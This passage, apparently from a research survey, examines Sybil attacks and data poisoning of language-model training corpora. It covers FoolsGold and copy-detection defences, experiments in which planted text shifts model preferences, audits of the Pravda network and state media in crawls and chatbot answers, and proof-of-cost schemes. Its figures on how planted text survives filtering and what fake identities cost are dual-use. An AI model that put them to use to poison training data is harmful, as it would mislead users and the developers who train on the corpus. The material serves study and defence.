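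Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils with a common goal will send more similar updates than honest participants with different data. The server adds up each participant's past updates and scores how closely the directions of each pair of totals match, with 1 meaning an exact match. Each participant's preliminary weight is 1 minus its highest score with any other participant. A participant whose highest score is 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one whose highest score is 0.10 gets 0.90.

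This is not enough against a large group, since 990 Sybils with a weight of 0.05 each would still count as much as 49 full participants. FoolsGold therefore rescales the weights and pushes very low ones to zero. It also reduces the penalty for honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil. In the digit test, FoolsGold prevented an attack by 990 Sybils on ten honest participants, but the same attack succeeded without the step that pushes low weights to zero.

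FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by their similarity to one another. In a test on network traffic, it also penalised an honest participant by mistake. Fung and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the method could still defeat it with enough Sybils. In one setting this took at least ten Sybils for each honest participant who held opposing data, whereas under plain averaging the Sybils only had to outnumber those participants.

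An older defence, Multi-Krum, does the reverse and discards the updates that lie farthest from the rest. This can remove a lone attacker, but a large group of Sybils can make the honest participants look like the outliers. The method failed once Sybils made up more than about a third of participants. When Fung and colleagues combined the two defences, they stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time.

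FoolsGold would be hard to use on a web corpus. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, point out that FoolsGold compares every participant with every other, so the work grows with the square of their number. The Olmo team had 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication, which would make about 47 quintillion pairs. A developer could compare domains instead, but would still need a way to tell suspicious similarity from innocent similarity. Honest participants in Fung and colleagues' tests remained distinguishable even when their data overlapped, but honest pages that give the same correct date might not be, because they would all push the model towards the same answer.

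### What shared errors reveal

Database researchers have found a way to judge agreement between sources that takes account of copying. False stories spread between websites even when nobody runs a Sybil attack. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, proposed detecting such copying from the mistakes that sources share. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources will often agree when they are right but seldom make the same mistake.

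Suppose that two websites each answer correctly 80 percent of the time, and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, the probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and the probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.4 percent. If one site instead copies 80 percent of its answers from the other and finds the rest independently, the probabilities change as follows.

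| Result on one question | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 64.0% | 76.8% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | Multiplied by 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | Divided by 5 |

One shared wrong answer is therefore as strong a sign of copying as about 20 shared correct ones. For example, two pairs of websites might each agree on eight questions out of ten, with the first pair sharing eight correct answers and the second sharing six correct answers and two wrong ones. If copying and independence seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of copying is now about 15 percent for the first pair and over 99 percent for the second.

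The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the mistake is. If a question had only one plausible wrong answer, such as a popular misconception, a shared error would multiply the odds by about 4 instead of 40.

Finding the shared errors requires knowing the truth, and finding the truth by voting requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both the true answers and the copying repeatedly. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is entirely correct, and two others copy a source with several errors, so a simple majority gets three employers wrong. At first the method gives an 87 percent chance of copying between the correct source and another that shares three of its answers. Once the discounted votes indicate that those three answers are true, this estimate falls to 18 percent, while the estimates for the real copiers stay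 above 95 percent. The method then gets four employers right, and all five when it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

A copier keeps part of its vote, because it may have found some answers itself. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had learned from other questions that the eight B pages copied each other, again at a rate of 80 percent. The first page would count as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on. Together, the eight would count as about 1.25 votes against A's five, and no number of further copies would noticeably raise the total.

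The researchers tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote among the shops gave the right authors for 71 percent of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83 percent, also weighting the shops by their accuracy raised it to 87 percent, and allowing for similar spellings and lists raised it to 89 percent. Shops that were copied often were not necessarily accurate. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right 58 percent of the time.

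These shops were mostly careless, not hostile, so the team also simulated sources that tried to make a false answer win. Against 25 other sources, even 1,000 simple copiers could not change one answer. But six falsifiers could change one when they looked more like independent sources, and four could when they came from a source that was accurate on everything else. Changing five answers took more than 700 of the otherwise accurate kind, while 100 or fewer of the independent-looking kind could change 50.

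Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, restate the method and its assumptions. The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions, and it treats answers that don't match exactly as different unless a measure of similarity is added. Bookshop listings meet these conditions well. To use the method on web text, a developer would have to extract comparable claims from pages that use different words, and then compare sites across many subjects. Shared errors could clearly expose a network of sites that copies its ordinary content from a common source. If the sites agree only on the one claim their operator wants to promote, a developer who does not already know that the claim is false has almost nothing to compare.

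## Measurements of crawls, archives and public chatbots

Researchers who study real crawls and public chatbots need to find out separately whether planted text gets into training data, whether it changes a model, and whether chatbots repeat it. A chatbot may also repeat planted text that it fetched from a web page but was never trained on.

### How much text comments could carry

Graf and colleagues estimated how much text outsiders could get into a corpus by commenting on other people's websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive, replaced the comments in the saved copies with test comments averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through extraction software and filters from the Olmo pipeline. They posted nothing on live sites.

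Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. The extraction software kept 71.9 percent of the test comments, and 5.5 percent of those were on pages that passed the filters. (The rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8 percent, the language filter 40.4 percent of what was left, and the quality filter 47.1 percent of what was left after that.) Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt to comment on a random crawled page will put text in the corpus:

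0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, which is 0.067 percent. The comparison is rough because the 0.13 percent is a share of the pages a crawler saved, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents in a processed collection. Filtering removes most saved pages, so comments could appear in more than 0.13 percent of the documents that remain. But reaching such a share would require somebody to post on every page that takes comments, about 75 million pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion.

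In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23 percent) accepted posts without an account. If those pages pass the filters as often as the others, such posts could reach about 0.03 percent of crawled pages, less than half of Wikipedia's figure. This estimate is roughly an upper bound, because some sites may also block automated posts in ways that don't show in a saved page.

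Removing duplicates made no difference. The filter that Graf and colleagues used compares whole documents. A comment is only a small part of a page, so the filter treats a thousand pages with the same comment as different documents. They did not test the last of the Olmo team's three passes, which removes long passages repeated across the corpus.

Comments are a problem for any defence that counts domains. If one person posts the same claim in comments on a hundred blogs, it appears on a hundred real domains with honest, unconnected owners. Even a developer who traced every owner could wrongly conclude that a hundred people had made the claim.

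Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. The advertisements were missing because they load only when a browser opens the page.

They also tested the effect of having a language model reword web pages before training, as some developers do. After rewording, planted gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents and trigger phrases in 6.7 percent, but a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Rewording would therefore disrupt the backdoors in earlier experiments much more than it would disrupt an ordinary false claim.

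### What the planted text did to models

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues trained several from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They planted short texts in the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and varied the texts' share of the tokens from 0.001 to 0.1 percent. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted texts did so slightly more than half the time. The table gives the increase in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of companies.

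| Weights | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect was clear, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones. The largest model still showed more than half of the effect when the planted text was cut to a hundredth of its original amount. Tuning on chat examples that contained none of the planted text then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The figures in the table are for planted text formatted as a conversation. When the planted text was ordinary prose, the effect disappeared after tuning, with the largest model 0.3 points below the unpoisoned one.

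Each pair of companies had only 20 test statements, so differences of two or three points may be chance. Part of the decline may also come from a change in the test's layout. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same layout as its planted text, but every tuned model in a chat layout. A preference that a model learned from ordinary prose might still exist in its weights without showing up in the chat layout.

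These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models kept their shifted preferences through later training. Zhang's team spread 0.1 percent of the tokens over 100 comparisons. Graf's team used the same share on a single pair, yet a smaller effect remained after tuning.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that outsiders could alter web datasets. They calculated that 60 dollars would have been enough to control 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large collections. They then searched two datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

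The best-known candidate for a real attack is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that translate and republish material from other pro-Kremlin sources. It resembles a Sybil attack because what appears to be one operation uses many domains. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) audited how much of this material Common Crawl has archived.

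DFRLab compared the English-language site's list of its pages with the archive's index. In November 2024 the archive held 37 of the site's articles. A year later it held roughly 40,000, and the site itself had grown much faster. Even if all 40,000 were in one crawl of 2.2 billion pages, they would make up about 0.002 percent of it. But they could be most of the text on a minor story that few others cover.

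DFRLab thinks that Common Crawl began to archive more of the site because its crawler now rated the domain more highly. Links from well-connected sites can raise a domain's rating. DFRLab's earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's websites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Wikipedia's editors may have added these links in good faith, but the links still count as endorsements of the sites.

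A page in the archive is not necessarily used to train a model, so DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had learned such text. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest.

DFRLab could not run a useful test on the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer, so it tested other material. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence campaign, although Common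 Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that a text was in the training data. It does not show where the model got the text, since other sites may have copied the RT article, or that the model's answers changed. A model may complete a false article from its first sentence and still answer correctly when asked about the laboratories. DFRLab did not test that, so its prediction that the archived Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes beyond its measurements.

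The model's failure to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived text doesn't always reach a model. That is true in general, but the test can't confirm it in this case, because models reproduce only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that were repeated many times. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

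*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the makers of a multilingual model excluded domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and knew of no earlier model whose makers had done so. Once investigators have identified the network's domains, developers can use one list to exclude them all, however many there are. The list cannot remove copies of the network's articles on domains that nobody has linked to the network.

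### State media in finished corpora

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured text that had already passed a developer's filters. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for pages from state media, defined broadly enough to include the BBC as well as RT, and found 118 million articles. Only 58 million would remain after deduplication across the whole collection, because FineWeb's developers deduplicated each archive separately.

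State media supplied 0.36 percent of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025, while the proportion of state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 percent. These figures imply that controlled outlets' share of all English pages grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent, while that of independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent. The sharpest change came after mid-2024, and Li, Haider and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of crawling. They used labels from 2025, which count Voice of America as controlled, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise in the controlled proportion of state media pages, from 33 to 82 percent.

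In voting terms, the controlled outlets gained influence mostly because others stopped voting, and no outlet needed a false identity. A Sybil attacker with a fixed number of pages likewise gains influence whenever honest publishers block the crawler.

State media's share of pages is much higher in languages with little text on the web. It was 17.8 percent in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, and over half of the state media pages in each language came from controlled outlets. In Russian and Chinese, which have far more text from other sources, the shares were 1.0 and 0.2 percent.

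Counting domains misses much of a government's influence. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced wording instead. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long overlaps with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 news articles from an app that promotes official ideology. Over 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

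Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a list of state outlets would have missed most of them. These documents resemble a Sybil attack more than the Pravda pages do, because one author's words appear under many names. But the newspapers are real organisations, and some of the other sites may have copied the text on their own initiative. In Bara's terms, many of the copies would be epistemic Sybils, even where no identity is fake.

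Waight and colleagues then tested whether commercial models reproduced the text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material, and the models returned the remaining words 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as for ordinary phrases from Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

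They also continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese text, then gave it standard post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Random Chinese web pages also moved answers in that direction, so the scripts do not account for the whole shift. But scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted state news on the same topics and dates. The scripts may therefore have added something that ordinary state reporting lacked, although the experiment did not vary the number of names on the articles.

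Commercial chatbots show a pattern that fits this experiment. Waight and colleagues had nine annotators make blind comparisons of Chinese and English answers to the same questions, and the Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of cases. Other Chinese text could also produce such a difference, and Waight and colleagues say none of their six studies is decisive alone. They also believe the influence so far has probably been unintentional. Governments wrote the material for human readers, and developers collected it because it was free and plentiful.

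### What public chatbots cite

In March 2025 the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated these stories in 33 percent of their answers. The headline attributes this to training data, but a test of answers alone cannot establish the cause.

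Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the NewsGuard test because NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring rules, some of the questions were obscure, and the 33 percent included answers that mentioned a story to flag it as false. In April 2025 they ran their own test, with 13 questions, on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

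Only 21 answers (5 percent) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false confirmations but never cited the network. Its errors must have come from another source, such as its training data, a different website or a guess, and the citations don't show which.

The figures were much higher in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk. The researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover, then analysed 128 answers from each of two models. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

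| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, answers that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, answers that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of all 128 answers that presented it as true | about 20% | about 34% |

The 5 percent and 70 percent figures differ partly because Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a claim, while GDI also counted answers that repeated it with a warning. The bottom row is the fairer comparison. GDI also asked only about topics with little coverage, so its figures don't measure how often users encounter such topics.

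One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI asked Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. Claude repeated the Russian Defence Ministry's claim but added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude's answer handled the repeated reports well because it treated them as one source.

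Later in the year, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) published *LLM grooming, measured*, the largest of these studies, for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, and counted citations of sources that hostile states owned or influenced. Such sources appeared in 34.6 percent of the answers in Russian, 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian.

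The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations. Most went to openly state-run media and institutions. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and it was similar, at 20.9 percent, for answers in Russian about Sweden's election that year. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the way assistants choose sources in each language explains the differences better than a coordinated campaign does. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

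In October 2025, ISD, a research group that monitors disinformation, found that four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of their answers about the war in Ukraine, and did so more often when the question was slanted in Russia's favour.

### Why citations do not measure training

A chatbot's citation shows that a search tool returned the page when somebody asked a question. Text learned in training normally produces no citation, because a model's weights contain no list of the pages that shaped them. Alyukov and colleagues write in an appendix that all four chatbots they audited could search the web and that the software determined when they searched. A link to Pravda in one of their answers is therefore evidence about the search, and researchers can't infer anything about the training data from a missing link.

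Missing citations do not rule out retrieval. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, one of which left no citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out the sources. The date of a claim can sometimes show whether a model retrieved it. The claim about Volnoye was only weeks old when the models repeated it, so they almost certainly found it by searching.

GDI tested the effect of sources more directly by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and comparing 34 pairs of answers. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13), though the sample was too small to show whether the list helped. The claim may have been available on other sites, or the model may have needed little supporting text to agree with it. Researchers would have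 to ask again with search turned off to distinguish these explanations.

### Manipulation or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They reason that if the network had manipulated the chatbots successfully, its sites should appear in answers to many kinds of questions. But all 34 citations of Pravda came in answers to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon ran 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three questions concerned well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and no answers to them cited Pravda.

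This is good evidence that missing coverage lets the network into search results, but it does not rule out manipulation, because a propagandist may fill a gap on purpose. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until a search finds little else on the subject. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this can happen but doubt that it explains Pravda, which copies pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media cover them. This dispute is about the network's intentions, which do not change the difficulty for a chatbot that finds only one side of a story.

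The Latvian study also limits the missing-coverage explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that chatbots cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, where missing coverage can't be the reason. Their results mostly concern open state media, while the earlier audit by Alyukov's team looked for a covert network, so the two sets of findings are compatible. But the Latvian results suggest that a chatbot's choice of Russian-language sources exposes users to far more state-linked material than Pravda does.

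Neither explanation makes the Pravda results an example of outvoting. Suppose that nobody except the network has written about the laboratories in Armenia. The network then supplies 100 percent of the text on the subject, whether it has one page or 150 pages on 150 domains. The extra domains don't outvote any honest sources, because there are none. They may help a crawler or a search engine find the story, but none of the audits compared a claim on one domain with the same claim on many.

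A single false identity can be enough in such a gap. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a *Guardian* report on a website that posed as an American think tank and received Israeli funding. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, none with a byline. It relied on volume and the appearance of expertise, without needing to pose as many organisations. The column gives no evidence of how much chatbots' answers changed.

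The number of identities starts to matter when an honest publisher covers a topic that only the network had covered. If a fact-checker publishes one page about the laboratories and the network has only one, an ideal model trained on both would divide its probability equally between them. If the network has 150 pages that survived deduplication, the fact-checker's share would be less than 1 percent. Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling such gaps with reliable reporting, which would work best where the network has few versions of a story or where the system gives more weight to the better source.

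Their three questions about well-known stories are the closest these audits come to a contest of this kind, because both the Pravda network and its critics had published a lot about those stories. None of the chatbots' 96 answers to those questions cited a Pravda site.

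## The record of charging for identities

A network can publish 150 pages on an obscure subject because each extra page costs almost nothing. A proof of cost would change that by making people spend something scarce before a system accepts their name, message or page. Engineers have proposed or used such charges for email, digital money and online accounts.

### Stamps made of computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, wanted to deter bulk mailers without charging friends for postage. They proposed that the sender's computer should first solve a calculation that depends on the message, the recipient and the time. Solving it might take ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. A thousand calculations had to take about a thousand times as much work as one, so that bulk mailers couldn't save work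 by solving many together. People could exempt their regular correspondents. For welcome bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, a central pricing authority would hold a secret shortcut to the calculation and charge money for using it.

Adam Back invented a simpler scheme in 1997 without knowing of this proposal. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a stamp that needs no authority. The sender's computer writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and a counter, and puts it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The computer keeps changing the counter until the string begins with, say, 20 zeros, which makes the line a valid stamp. Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error, and each try has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, so a stamp takes about a million tries on average. The recipient's computer checks the stamp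 by hashing the line once and counting the zeros. Requiring another zero doubles the sender's average work without adding to the recipient's.

The recipient also checks that the address and date are right and that nobody has used the stamp before. An attacker could still spend a year making stamps that are all valid on the same day. To prevent this, Back proposed including a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

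Hashcash requires computation for each message rather than for each identity, so a spammer with a thousand addresses does the same work per message as a spammer with one. Deciding how much computation to require is difficult.

### A price that stops spammers

Laurie and Clayton estimated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004) that a spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to run. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and might do so again if requiring a puzzle for each email reduced the supply. At that rate, 2,000 emails a day would cover the dollar and earn another dollar in profit. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit a machine to 2,000 emails a day.

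But spammers could also hijack other people's computers and pay nothing. If they had a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes.

An average machine sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so both limits look generous. Laurie and Clayton then examined the email that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday. They allowed for honest people's computers being up to four times slower than those a spammer would buy.

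| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the limit in an hour of use | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine runs all night, while many people switch on a computer just before they write. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring proof of work for every email was not viable. They wanted honest and dishonest senders' resources to differ by many orders of magnitude, but found a difference of only four or eight times.

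This result is calculated rather than tested, since no large email provider made such stamps compulsory, and it covers only the simplest scheme. Back objected that senders might have to compute a stamp only when they first write to somebody. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this could change the figures but would add many complications. According to a CircleID article, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable for email. The article also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with reputation. A machine that starts sending email for the first time has an over 95 percent chance of sending spam, so the system can treat it as more suspect than an established sender.

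### Making newcomers pay

Suspicion of newcomers also does harm, which Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed with a simple game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round, strangers meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the cooperator loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When new names are free, a player can cheat, drop the name and come back as a newcomer.

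The players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues": veterans sometimes cheat them, and newcomers put up with it until they have a good record. A player who cheats and starts again under a new identity then loses more than the cheating gained. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. If new players replace a tenth of the group each round, the group loses about 5 percent of the points it could have had, and honest newcomers bear that loss.

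An entry fee could replace the dues, but it has to deter the richest cheater. Suppose a rich player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Honest play is worth about ten points to either. Cheating gains one extra point a round, so the fee must be worth at least one point to the rich player. The same fee is worth 100 points to a poor player, ten times the value of the game, so poor players stay out.

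### The price of a fake account

Phone checks are the most familiar way websites make accounts harder to open. The platform sends a code to a phone number, and an honest person can enter it in a few seconds. Someone who wants a thousand accounts can buy the codes from companies that run racks of SIM cards.

In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reported average prices for account verification codes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks sellers of the codes for more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

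At those prices, a thousand British codes cost $100 and a thousand Japanese ones nearly $5,000. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification, so regulation can probably strengthen phone checks. But an operator needs to pay the Japanese price only if the account must look Japanese. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram, however, show the user's number. In the 30 days before national elections, the average price of a code rose by 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, but the team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

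These are asking prices for codes. COTSI's *Methodology* weights them by the number of codes each seller has in stock. A working account can cost more because some codes fail. When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent. The index also doesn't count the fake accounts in use, so it can't show how many more there would be without phone checks.

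An operator can also spread one purchase over many accounts. In their study of shared purchases, Maleki and colleagues used prices from 2013 and 2014, when a single code cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost as much as 42 cents. One card could verify at least five Google accounts, so each account cost at most 8.4 cents. Raising the price of single codes by a cent would have charged people who wanted one account more without affecting operators who used SIM cards. Limiting each number to three accounts would have removed the operators' advantage without raising the price of a first account, though people with good reasons to keep more accounts would have been worse off.

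A new account has no history, but operators can also buy accounts that have one, so one person's dues can benefit another. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 4,641 YouTube channels for sale on one marketplace, with a combined 823 million subscribers and a total asking price of $160.4 million. Actual sales are harder to observe. The site's 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount, which include accounts on any platform, totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each.

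### Bitcoin stops counting names

Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses hash puzzles to decide who adds the next block of transactions to a shared record. Participants called miners compete to solve each puzzle, and the winner also receives new coins. A miner with 10 percent of the network's computing power wins about 10 percent of the blocks, whether it works under one name or a thousand.

Influence in Bitcoin depends instead on wealth, in the form of computing equipment. *Beyond Identity Creation*, a later paper by Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), puts the advantage of specialised mining hardware over an ordinary computer at about 65 million to one, so someone with a laptop has practically no vote. Large operations also save money by sharing buildings and staff, which favours further concentration. Bitcoin is still partly vulnerable to Sybil attacks, because its software picks which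 other machines to connect to from a list of addresses, and an attacker who controls enough addresses can cut a participant off from honest machines.

Security by spending is also expensive for honest participants. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual argument that it can't be worthwhile: defenders must spend at least a fixed fraction of what attackers spend, and more than the value of what they are protecting. Because a failed attacker can try again, defenders must spend this much every time, and the total soon exceeds what the target is worth. The notes also cite less pessimistic work. With the algorithm in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019), honest participants' costs grow roughly with the square root of the attacker's spending once an attack is large. If the attacker spends 100 times as much, honest participants spend about ten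 times as much.

Bitcoin avoids part of the problem by paying miners in a currency that it creates itself. A training corpus has nothing similar to pay honest authors with. The larger difference is that Bitcoin uses computing power mainly to settle the order of valid payments, and almost any order will do if everyone accepts it. Anyone running the software can check that a payment has a valid signature and that the payer has the coins. Neither agreement nor spending can settle the factual claims in training text, such as when a bridge opened.

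In the earlier example, five unconnected authors give answer A and one operator publishes answer B on eight pages. A developer could instead give each page influence in proportion to the money its publisher had burned for it. If each of the five authors burned $1 and the operator burned $100 in total, B would have 95 percent of the influence whether the operator published eight pages or one. The extra names would no longer help the operator, but the operator would still win by burning more money.

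### What a place on the web costs

Web publishers already pay for domain names and hosting. These charges don't limit the number of apparent authors very well, since extra bylines, free blogs and comments cost nothing. A site's age and its links from other sites are harder to get quickly, but a buyer can take over a site that already has them, as with YouTube channels.

Writing the text used to be the main expense for anyone who wanted many different pages on one subject. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents for each false fact in their experiments, which would once have needed a large staff. Human checks such as CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to stop automated posting, add little cost. *ProCAPTCHA* reports that companies employing people to solve CAPTCHAs charge as little as $1 to $3 per thousand.

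A one-off charge also works out to less per month the longer an identity lasts. An identity that costs $12 to create has cost a dollar a month after one year and ten cents a month after ten. Levine and colleagues therefore favour recurring fees. *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*, by Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov, proposed a protocol, named after Sisyphus, in which identities expire unless their owners keep solving puzzles.

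Maleki and colleagues developed this idea in November 2026. In their scheme, every identity must finish a calculation by the same deadline in each period. The calculation depends on the identity's own key and on a random value released when the period starts, so nobody can do it early or use one result for two identities. Its steps must run one after another, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. The best ordinary processors are only two to eight times faster at it than a slow computer, compared with a thousand to ten million times for hash puzzles. An operator with 1,000 active identities would need between 125 and 500 fast processor cores running at once. The processor time costs less than a cent per identity per month, so the scheme's main effect is to limit how many identities an operator can keep active at once, rather than to cost them much money.

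Requiring participants to keep repeating a calculation would suit a network whose members are online together, but a saved page stays in the training text without any renewal. A developer could accept text only from domains that had kept up the calculation, but would lose every page whose author had died, abandoned the site or never heard of the scheme.

### A hypothetical fee on web text

One or more developers might instead charge for each domain, page, or document that passes the filters and enters the corpus. The following figures are invented.

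| Assumption | Small honest publisher | State-funded network |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $2,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Domains | 1 | 150 |
| Pages per year | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Documents admitted to the corpus | 200 | 15,000 |

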